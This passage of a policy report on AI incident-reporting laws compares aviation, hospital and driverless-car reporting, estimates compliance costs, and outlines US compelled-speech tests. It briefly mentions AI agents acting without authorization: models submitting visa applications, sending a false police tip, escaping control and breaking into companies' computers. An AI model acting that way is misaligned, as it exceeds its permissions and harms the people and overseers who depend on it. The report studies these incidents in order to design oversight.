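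Wei and Heim, citing a 2015 study by Dolbeer, give a much higher figure of 91% for the share of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft that were reported to the FAA. AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase* (2015), a trade-press article on Dolbeer's 2015 findings, gives a lower rate for all civil aviation, 47% in 2009–2013, up from 42% in the previous five years.

Both figures can be right only if most strikes on private and other non-commercial flights go unreported. Commercial aircraft accounted for 85% of reported strikes in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). If the split was similar a decade earlier, only about one in eight strikes on other flights would have been reported. That is possible, since small airports presumably have fewer staff to look for dead birds on the runway, but the 91% figure is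 somewhat uncertain even for commercial flights.

The scheme was also partly mandatory by then. Since January 2012, an FAA order has required air traffic staff to report every bird strike they become aware of. Their reports made up 7% of the database in the 2015 study and added information to another 7%. The great majority of reports still came from people with no duty to file them.

Hospitals reported far less, even where the law required it. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two studies based on the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008. Reviewers had used the records to identify events in which care harmed a patient, and the inspector general asked the hospitals which of these events their reporting systems had picked up. The January study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not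 Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that staff had not reported 86% of them. Of the 293 events, staff reported 40, hospitals investigated 28, and five led to a change in policy or practice.

The July study examined whether hospitals had reported the events to state governments. About 60% of the events happened in states with a reporting system, but only 12% of all the events were of a kind that a state required hospitals to report, and hospitals reported only 1%. In states with reporting systems, narrow definitions therefore excluded most of the harm, and hospitals reported only about one in twelve of the events they were required to report.

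A mostly voluntary scheme recorded nearly half of all bird strikes, while mandatory schemes recorded about 8% of the hospital events they covered. The type of event seems to matter at least as much as whether the law requires a report, so this difference doesn't show that voluntary schemes work better in general. A bird strike usually leaves a carcass or a smear on the aircraft, and nobody gets blamed for it. An infection caught in the hospital can look like part of the original illness, and reporting it may get a colleague into trouble.

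### How useful the reports are

An agency can receive many reports and still learn little from them. US medical-device makers must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. The malfunction rule is in effect a mandate to report near misses, so it gives some idea of what GovAI's proposal for AI might produce. Mandatory reporting certainly helps to increase the number of reports. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers complying with a mandate.

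When a device uses AI, many of these reports leave it unclear whether the AI contributed to the problem. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (35%) didn't contain enough information to tell, even though the companies had met their legal duty to report.

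*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analyzed 266 reported safety events with similar devices and found that 16% involved actual harm. Problems with input data, such as a poor-quality image, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm. A form that covers only software faults would miss both kinds of problem, as would the California and New York forms, which have no field for the cause.

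A company can also leave something it knows out of a report. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Since 2021, an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging.

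Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's Public Utilities Commission had already fined it $112,500. These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension of its California permits, which took its driverless cars off the state's roads within weeks of the crash, hurt it much more.

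The case shows that a mandate can work, but with limits. Because Cruise had a duty to report, the government could punish it for an omission that would have been legal in a press release. But the omission would have been much harder to prove if the taxi had not recorded the crash on video. An AI incident report would also be hard to check if nobody outside the company could see the logs.

NASA takes a different approach to quality in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the voluntary scheme it runs for the FAA. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically former pilots, air traffic controllers or mechanics, screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then sends back the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, removes all identifying details from its records and destroys the original. The calls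 make reports clearer and removing names protects reporters, but nobody can ask further questions once the name is gone.

### Whether reporting makes people safer

The ASRS exists because a warning from one airline's pilots did not reach other airlines. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their airline, but according to NASA (2021), there was no way to share the information with other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

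By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 278 reports. Many alerts lead to small, specific repairs. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway. Another alert revealed that pilots and controllers were using charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA arranged to correct them. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, so these repairs depend on cooperation.

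Nobody can say how many crashes these repairs prevented. The number of reports doesn't help, because it depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

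Wildlife strike data is a better test because it covers damage as well as strikes. Between 2000 and 2024, reported strikes at passenger airports rose from 12.70 to 41.29 per 100,000 takeoffs and landings, while damaging strikes barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. People seem to have become much more thorough about reporting harmless collisions with small birds. A 64% fall in the average weight of the birds reported fits that explanation.

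Reported wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft doubled between 2000 and 2015, from about 4,000 a year to about 8,000, because people reported strikes more honestly or diligently. Dolbeer, Begier and Weller (2018) point out in *The National Wildlife Strike Database* that the danger near airports fell over the same period, with damaging strikes there dropping from 398 to 259. Some news outlets misread the increase in reports as a sign of growing danger.

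Reporting may have helped reduce damaging strikes, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Airports use the database to decide which species to drive away, and damaging strikes fell only at low altitudes, where airports' programs can have an effect. They fell there even though populations of many large birds were growing. But at small airports used mainly by private aircraft, the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77% between 2000 and 2024, though it remained lower than at passenger airports.

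Even reports of harmless collisions were useful. By comparing thousands of engine strikes, researchers found that birds hit the left engine of jets more often than the right. Planes carry a red navigation light on the left and a green one on the right, so changing the red light might help birds avoid the planes.

The data on automated driving aren't yet enough on their own to answer the same kind of question. NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes over about ten months in cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. Teslas were involved in 273 of them. But many more Teslas were using such systems, and they transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer to complain. The count therefore doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous. NHTSA warned that the figures were not adjusted for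 the number of vehicles or miles driven.

Companies can fill that gap voluntarily. Researchers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combined crashes reported under the order with the company's mileage. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.78 for human drivers. The estimate for human drivers involves some guesswork, since people don't report every crash either, and the researchers worked for the company they were assessing. Still, the comparison would have been impossible without the mileage. An AI reporting law meant to track risk over time should therefore collect some measure of use, such as the number of tasks agents carry out, along with the incidents.

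### Why a legal duty goes unmet

In the inspector general's state study, hospitals' own systems had missed most of the events that went unreported despite a legal duty to report them. The hospitals were mainly failing to identify harm, rather than hiding events they knew about, so stiffer fines would have done little to fix the problem. Anthropic's late discovery of its models' visa applications was a similar failure of detection.

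Unclear rules also reduce reporting. Hospital staff didn't think they were supposed to report roughly 60% of the harmful events in the January study. Another quarter were of a kind that staff normally reported but hadn't reported this time. Many of the staff probably saw a known side effect of treatment and didn't think of it as an incident, rather than trying to hide it.

Companies can also exploit a vague rule. Wei and Heim report that when NHTSA's requirements didn't make clear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that problems were related to safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the same defects it had denied. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't disclose them even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints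 about data breaches.

A clear threshold can still be set too low or too high. NHTSA's order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2025 amendment allowed five days, exempted minor driverless-car crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, and dropped driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. These changes make compliance easier and keep many minor crashes out of the data, but a researcher looking for early warnings might have wanted some of those crashes. The changes also make it harder to compare crashes before and after the amendment.

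Fear of punishment can also discourage reporting. Denmark provides striking evidence because it kept its mandate but removed most of the risk to the person reporting. Danish air traffic controllers already had to report incidents, but they could face penalties for what they disclosed, and journalists could request the reports. In 2001 a new law made the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed within 72 hours, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage or substance abuse. Breaching the confidentiality became punishable. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

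The 65-fold increase in Danish aviation reports obviously doesn't mean that flying became 65 times more dangerous. Some of the increase may have come from publicity around the new law or from reports of less serious events, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these from the effect of the legal protection. But failure to report was an offense both before and after the change, so the duty to report can't explain the increase by itself.

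NASA's scheme offers US pilots a similar but narrower bargain. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

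The FAA generally can't use the report itself as evidence against the pilot either. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report as soon as they suspect a mistake, so the database probably contains more rule violations than a random sample of flights would. That skew is acceptable for learning purposes, because NASA gets a prompt account from someone who was there.

Legal protection doesn't remove every fear of reporting. Wei and Heim found that people worry about reprisals even in anonymous systems, and that staff may be reluctant to use an internal scheme if their employer has to pass reports to the government under its own name. Reporters can also fear how their colleagues will react.

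### Why voluntary schemes run alongside mandates

US airlines must report accidents, and their pilots can report mistakes to NASA. The two systems are compatible because the penalty waiver for NASA reports doesn't cover accidents. A pilot therefore can't use a confidential report to escape responsibility for a crash, and the authorities can learn about thousands of smaller problems without threatening people. An AI law could likewise protect reports of near misses but not reports of serious harm.

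Different people also notice different things. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for groups such as pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. At least ten sources besides the main one have contributed reports of wildlife strikes. In an emergency room, doctors and nurses identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers reported others. A mandate on one company usually collects only what that company's staff have seen and decided to pass on.

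Wei and Heim note that a regulator can have an incentive to discourage reports that might reflect badly on its own work. A separate body that receives reports has less of this incentive, but it also has less power to act on them.

In 2009, Dolbeer considered whether to make wildlife reporting mandatory and decided against it. At 39% coverage, the database was receiving more than 7,500 reports a year, enough to track national trends and identify the most dangerous species. The 2015 study reached the same conclusion. Dolbeer's main concern was that some airports and airlines took little part. An airport that doesn't record its own strikes can't tell which birds to deal with, however good the national figures are.

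This reasoning works for common events but not for rare ones. If birds hit planes 20,000 times in a year and 40% of the strikes are reported, there will still be 8,000 reports. If AI agents break into ten companies in a year and the same share is reported, there will be about four reports, and those may well cover the least embarrassing cases. Voluntary reporting therefore suits frequent, minor failures of AI systems, while rare and serious ones require mandatory reporting.

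Mandates can also change behavior in ways that voluntary schemes usually can't. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report a breach. NASA's scheme depends on not punishing people, so it can't create that kind of pressure.

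### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA receives more than 100,000 voluntary aviation safety reports a year from a very large workforce, so it makes no difference if a few pilots refuse to take part. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, and if one of them doesn't take part, a large part of the evidence is missing.

A well-designed reporting system can fail because too few companies join, as happened in the rail industry. The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its system on the ASRS and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. The number of railroads doesn't measure how many workers had access, but confidentiality and a trusted host were not enough to get most railroads to join. AI developers may be just as hard to recruit.

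The FAA also had help that AI regulators lack. It involved the industry early in designing the ASRS, and it runs some of its other programs with labor unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. Its close relationship with airlines made people more willing to report, but a similar relationship between an AI regulator and a few powerful developers could let those developers influence the regulator.

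Aviation's protections are also designed for individuals, and a pilot who makes an honest mistake is different from a company that released a product before it was ready. Some of NASA's conditions would poorly suit a developer with thousands of staff and millions of running agents. Such a company could easily violate some rule once in five years and then lose its protection just when regulators most needed its reports. A law could apply the waiver to individual engineers instead, but they usually fear their employer more than a fine.

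Crash investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and decades of practice. The US National Transportation Safety Board has no power to regulate, and it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, because they learn what happened. AI has no equivalent body and no agreed method for investigating incidents.

Even when an incident report leads to a correct diagnosis, the problem may be harder to fix reliably in AI than in aviation. An airport can repaint an X, and a mechanic can replace a cracked part. AI developers can retrain a model to make a failure less likely, but because the model's behavior is probabilistic, they usually can't be sure that the failure won't recur in a different situation.

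A lot of harm also happens far from the developer. An airline knows when one of its planes has crashed, but a developer may never learn that a customer's product, built on its model, gave someone dangerous medical advice. Pesticides may be a better comparison, because farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and consumers can all come across the harm. The US collects information from many of them through a large and rather untidy network of agencies. The Coast Guard's National Response Center is simpler to use, because it is a single point of contact for reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and other emergencies. It passes each report to the right agency, so the person reporting doesn't need to know which agency to contact.

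AI developers have a major advantage over hospitals because those that keep logs can search millions of transcripts for a failure that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did. A hospital may have no record of the moment when something went wrong. A mandate that required developers to search their logs could therefore achieve much better coverage for agents running on the developers' own computers than the inspector general found in hospitals. It would be far less effective for models that other people download and run.

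## What compliance costs

Searching millions of transcripts for incidents, as Anthropic did, costs much more than writing reports about the few that are found. People who argue about the "burden" of incident reporting often consider only one of these costs. The size of the burden matters in court as well as in politics, because US judges may ask whether a compelled disclosure is unduly burdensome.

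### Where the money goes

A reporting law creates five kinds of cost, most of which recur every year.

| Cost | One-off part | Recurring part |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Building tools that search agents' logs for unauthorized actions | Running the searches and reviewing what they flag |
| Deciding | Reading the law, writing a procedure and training staff | Judging whether each suspicious event meets the reporting threshold |
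| Reporting | Opening accounts with the agencies | Investigating, drafting, legal review and updates |
| Records | Setting up secure storage | Storing logs and retrieving them on request |
| Exposure | None | Lawsuits, penalties and lost customers |

Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate, and part of it is a transfer rather than a cost to society. If a report helps an injured person win compensation, that person gains what the company loses. Legislatures can also adjust the exposure by changing the penalties. Late amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

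Developers pay separately for safety frameworks, risk assessments and audits, even in a year without incidents. A framework costs most when the developer first writes it, while assessments recur with each new model and Illinois will require audits every year. An Illinois auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

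Shortly before the governor signed the Illinois bill, the law firm Akerman collected the industry's complaints, which were mainly about the audits. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that the state had no standards or qualified evaluators and warned of "process for process's sake". Another group, Chamber of Progress, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The complaint about standards is fair, since nobody can say what an audit will cost until the market for audits matures. But it has little bearing on incident reporting, and California and New York require no such audit.

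### How agencies estimate the paperwork

A US federal agency that wants to collect information from companies usually has to estimate the burden first and get approval from the White House budget office. The standard calculation is simple:

annual cost = respondents × reports per respondent per year × hours per report × hourly cost + fixed costs

The closest official figures on the cost of AI incident reporting are for automated driving, in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its crash-reporting order. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file a total of 9,574 reports and updates a year, each taking two hours at $126.29 an hour. That comes to about $2.4 million a year, or $22,000 per company.

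The two hours consist of one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. The hourly figure includes wages and benefits. It is probably somewhat low because NHTSA used a wage of $115 an hour for the lawyers and computer managers, and official statistics don't give exact wages for jobs that pay that much or more.

NHTSA's estimate counts only labor, mostly the time spent on the reports. It adds nothing for training because the agency expects companies that build or run driverless cars to monitor all their crashes anyway. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure only the costs the order adds. Assuming that companies already monitor for incidents would be riskier with AI agents, given that Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the police.

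The carmakers' trade association, Auto Innovators (2021), objected from the start that NHTSA's estimates left out relevant sources of burden. The association questioned the estimates again in 2026, as did the Texas Department of Transportation. NHTSA kept them, replying that many reports are straightforward and that the figures are averages.

NHTSA's first estimate was too low. In June 2021 it expected the order to take companies 12,539 hours a year. NHTSA (2021) raised this to 31,319 hours within months, after companies told it how long the reports took and it saw how many arrived. The current estimate is 19,208 hours, partly because NHTSA no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, update a report when they have learned nothing new, or repeat what another company has already reported.

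NHTSA's broad, objective definition of a crash also keeps down the cost of deciding what to report. Almost any physical impact that allegedly causes damage or injury counts, and a company must act on an allegation without waiting to verify it. By contrast, few events qualify under SB 53, but a developer may need several engineers and lawyers to judge whether a model's deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies will interpret vague definitions differently.

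State fiscal analyses mainly estimate what a bill will cost the state, so they provide little information about compliance costs. They can also go out of date quickly. When the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee analyzed SB 53 in August 2025, the bill still contained auditing requirements that are not in the final law.

### The federal estimate for cyber incidents

The most detailed official cost estimate is for reporting cyberattacks, so applying it to AI means extrapolating from another field. In April 2024, CISA proposed a rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) that would require companies in sectors such as energy, water and finance to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. The agency estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over ten years.

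| Cost to industry, 2024–2033 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and staying familiar with it | $1,055.5 million | 73% |
| Preserving data and records | $306.1 million | 21% |
| Completing reports | $79.1 million | 5% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $3.8 million | Under 1% |

Completing the reports is a small part of the total cost. CISA assumed that 316,244 organizations would fall under the rule and that 5% of them would have a reportable incident each year. An initial report would take three hours at $86.29 an hour, or about $259. A supplementary report, which is due when the organization learns more, would take seven and a half hours.

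Keeping the evidence would cost over eight times as much as the initial report. CISA's investigations produced an average of four terabytes of data per incident. It estimated cloud storage at $1,000 a year for two years and labor at $211. An AI developer could need far more storage if it kept complete logs for every agent, including those that did nothing wrong.

The largest cost is reading the rule, which would take each covered organization an average of 13 hours, worth $1,587. CISA also expected 12.9 million organizations to spend about 15 minutes each finding out that the rule didn't apply to them. That alone would cost $432 million, over five times as much as all the reports.

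Receiving the reports is expensive too. CISA estimated the government's cost at $1.2 billion and its annual budget for the program at $115.9 million. That annual budget comes to roughly $4,500 for each of the about 25,500 reports expected in the first year, though it also pays for analysis and for warnings to other organizations. CISA expected much of this cost regardless of how many organizations the rule covered. A state office that receives only a few AI reports a year will therefore probably spend more on each one, since it still needs staff who can understand them.

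These figures are rough because CISA had no comparable program to learn from. Its estimates of the cost to industry range from $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. The rule has also changed since then, and outsiders can't yet judge how much. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it and sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

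### An example for a frontier developer

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a large frontier developer might spend. Every number in this example is an assumption:

- An hour of staff time costs $300, over twice NHTSA's average, because AI engineers are expensive.
- Four full-time employees monitor agents, working 2,000 hours a year each.
- Their tools flag 1,000 suspicious events a year, and deciding whether each is reportable takes an hour.
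- Two events a year are reportable. Each takes 60 hours to investigate and report to one authority, and 10 more hours for each of three other authorities.
- Storing the logs costs $100,000 a year.

| Recurring cost | Hours | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 8,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Deciding | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| Reporting | 180 | $54,000 |
| Records | – | $100,000 |
| Total | 9,180 | $2,854,000 |

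Setting up the system might take another 1,000 hours, or $300,000, in the first year. The recurring total is about 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. The formula's main term (1 respondent × 2 reports × 90 hours × $300) accounts for $54,000, or 2% of the total. If the true figure were two and a half times as high, as it was with NHTSA's first estimate, the total would rise by only 3%.

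Monitoring accounts for most of the total, but how much of that cost should be attributed to the law is debatable. A careful developer would monitor its agents anyway, at least to keep them from breaking into another company's computers. If the developer in this estimate already employed the four monitors, the law would add about $454,000 a year. The increase would be much larger for a developer that currently does little monitoring, though its agents are also the ones that most need it.

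If developers must also report near misses, a developer with two harmful incidents a year would have 600 near misses to report, at the upper estimate of 300 for every harmful incident. The developer has already found and reviewed these events, so the added cost could be small or large, depending almost entirely on how much the law requires it to write about each one.

| What the law requires for near misses | Extra hours | Extra cost | New total |
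|---|---|---|---|
| A full report on each, to all four authorities | 54,000 | $16.2 million | $19.1 million |
| A two-hour form for each, to one authority | 1,200 | $360,000 | $3.2 million |
| A summary every three months, at 40 hours each | 160 | $48,000 | $2.9 million |

The first version would occupy 27 full-time employees, plainly a bad use of their time. The third would cost less than the two incident reports. The objection that near-miss reporting is too expensive is therefore strong against a badly designed rule but weak against one that requires periodic summaries and reserves full reports for the most serious cases.

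In its latest review, NHTSA decided not to collect reports of near misses, partly because of the burden. But it has thousands of reportable driverless car crashes a year to learn from, while frontier AI has had hardly any reportable incidents.

### One event, several reports

Each jurisdiction where a developer operates can require its own report of the same event. The factory death described earlier would require reports to New York, the EU's AI Office and California, on three different deadlines. If the developer also operated in Illinois, it would have to notify two more offices there.

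In the example above, the extra writing needed to report to three additional authorities costs only $18,000 a year. Keeping the reports consistent is a bigger problem. A developer might tell New York after three days that a sensor had failed, and tell California after two weeks that the model had ignored an order. Both statements could be honest, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the discrepancy against the developer. The same few engineers would also have to help with every version. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline that requires a finished analysis of the cause will lead to either an unreliable report or an unrealistic amount of work.

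Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a single cybersecurity incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists duplicate reporting and record-keeping among the concerns that companies may want to raise before the White House finishes its review.

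One remedy is to let a company file once, through a single entry point that forwards the report to every authority that needs it. The authorities would first have to agree on a form. If they combined all their questions, a developer that owed a short statement to California would have to complete something closer to the EU's template. A better form would have a short common core, with extra questions only where an authority requires them.

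Another way to reduce compliance costs is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts a report made to another. CISA's proposed rule would excuse a company from reporting an incident to CISA if the company must already give substantially similar information to another federal agency. This applies only if the two agencies have signed an agreement to share information, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA proposes sweeping cyber incident reporting for U.S. companies* explains. CISA expected the savings to exceed the cost of negotiating these agreements but couldn't estimate the savings because no agreements existed yet. In September 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*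 (2026).

SB 53 and New York's law both let the state accept a federal standard in place of its own. This would eliminate duplicate state and federal reports, but only once a suitable federal standard exists and the state has approved it. CISA's cyber rule seems unlikely to qualify on its own, because a model can escape control and injure someone without any cyberattack.

Illinois sets a harder test than California and New York for accepting a federal standard, which Akerman says must also require independent audits. A federal rule that covers only incident reports might therefore replace the reports to California and New York but not those to Illinois. None of these provisions affects a developer's obligations to the EU.

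The states could remove much of the remaining duplication without waiting for Congress. Their definitions of a critical safety incident are nearly identical, so they could accept a common form and deadline. Late amendments to California's SB 53 already prevent another layer of duplication by barring the state's cities and counties from adding their own rules for frontier models.

### Small companies and open models

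Very few companies have to pay to comply with the state laws, which gives supporters a strong reply to complaints about cost. Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen meet both the revenue and the computing thresholds. These companies can afford a few million dollars a year, and most presumably have safety and legal teams already. A company with little revenue must still report incidents if it trains a frontier model, but training at that scale is too expensive for small businesses.

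That reply holds only if the thresholds stay where they are. Matias and Zhang's proposal to spread reporting across the supply chain would bring in many more companies, and CISA's proposed rule gives some idea of the effect. It would cover 316,244 organizations, of which 310,855 are small, according to CRN's *CISA: Nearly 311,000 'Small Entities' Covered By Proposed Cyberattack Reporting Rules*. If an AI law covered 100,000 businesses and each spent as much on reading it as CISA assumed for its own rule, they would spend a total of $159 million before filing any reports.

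Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. One full-time employee at CISA's average rate for people who complete reports would cost about $173,000 a year. That is 0.03% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 17% for one with sales of $1 million. A duty to monitor could therefore strengthen the large developers that the laws were meant to restrain, either by driving small companies out of the market or by leading them to buy only from large developers that handle compliance for them.

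A lighter duty could avoid most of this. It could require small companies to report only serious harm that they actually learn about, on a short form, without having to employ monitors. NHTSA's order is a useful precedent because it applies only to manufacturers and operators that the agency has named and served, so nobody else has to read it to find out whether it applies. An AI regulator could likewise notify the companies it wanted to cover, although it would first have to identify them.

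Developers of open models can't see the logs of people who download and run their models, however much they spend. A law that required them to monitor every copy would in practice forbid them to publish the weights. A duty to pass on credible warnings would cost far less, since they would need little more than a public address for complaints and someone to read them. The company that runs the model has the logs, so a wider law should place the main duty to report on that company. This would still miss criminals who run a model themselves, because they won't report their own misuse.

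## How US courts judge laws that compel companies to disclose

A company that challenges a disclosure law in a US court can object to the cost of complying, but its stronger argument is usually that the law forces it to speak. The First Amendment prohibits the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has long held that this freedom includes a right to stay silent. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), for example, it ruled that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his license plate.

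A law that makes a company report dates and figures dictates what the company has to say, just as a law that makes someone display a motto does. Companies as well as individuals have a right not to be compelled to speak. A law can violate that right even if only the government will read the report. California argued otherwise in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. The judges rejected the argument, citing a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court stopped California from making charities disclose their major donors to the state.

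The main exception is for laws that regulate what people do and affect speech only incidentally. For example, the rule that surgeons must explain an operation's risks to get a patient's consent mainly regulates surgery. Courts uphold such a law if it is a rational way to address a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* cautions that the Supreme Court has not often used this exception to save a law. California invoked it in *NetChoice* and lost because the rule's main effect was to make companies write reports.

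### The three tests

A law that compels speech can be constitutional if the government has a good enough reason for it. Courts use three main tests to decide how good the reason must be. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that laws rarely survive the strictest test, while most disclosure laws survive the most lenient one. Opposing parties therefore argue most over which test applies.

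**Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what a speaker must say. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive rule would work. A North Carolina law failed this test in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). It required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they raised went to charity. The figure was factual and useful to donors, but the state could have published it itself.

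**The Central Hudson test** is an intermediate standard for commercial speech, which courts usually define as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. If the speech is truthful and concerns something legal, the government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during an energy crisis, New York had ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for efficient devices that might reduce consumption.

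A disclosure law can pass this test. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied the test and allowed California to make large companies report their own greenhouse gas emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

**The Zauderer test** is the most lenient and covers some compelled commercial disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. They could still owe court costs, which the advertisement didn't mention, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), reasoning that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because its information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding a fact.

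Ohio could require the disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to preventing deception. The state didn't have to survey the public to prove that people were confused, or show that no less restrictive rule would have worked. The Court added that an unjustified or unduly burdensome requirement might still be unconstitutional.

Much of the litigation takes place before trial, when a company asks for a preliminary injunction to block the law while the case continues. The company has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. In speech cases, showing that it will probably win is nearly enough to meet the other requirements, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. A court can therefore block a state's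 law for years before the state has had a chance to present all its evidence. Most of the decisions described below are rulings on preliminary injunctions, so they are predictions about who will win.

### The questions a judge asks

A judge who has decided that a law compels speech will usually work through four questions.

1. Is the speech commercial? In close cases, courts consider whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. If the speech isn't commercial, strict scrutiny normally applies.
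2. Is it purely factual? A price is a fact, while a judgment about whether a product is good for society is an opinion.
3. Is it uncontroversial? If a commercial disclosure fails this question or the previous one, the government has to satisfy Central Hudson.
4. Is it justified, and not too burdensome? San Francisco lost on this point in 2019. It had required a health warning to cover 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, although its own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

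Some judges skip the middle questions when a law can pass Central Hudson, because it then doesn't matter whether the law also qualifies for the easier test. The table applies the questions to some hypothetical laws that apply to a company selling chatbot subscriptions.

| What the law requires | Probable test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| State the monthly fee on the sign-up page | Zauderer | The law survives. |
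| Fill half of every advertisement with the fee and cancellation terms | Zauderer | The law fails because it is too burdensome. |
| Warn buyers that chatbots cause loneliness, although researchers disagree | Central Hudson | The law probably fails. |
| Publish the company's views on which political opinions are hateful | Strict scrutiny | The law almost certainly fails. |

### How the easiest test became harder to use

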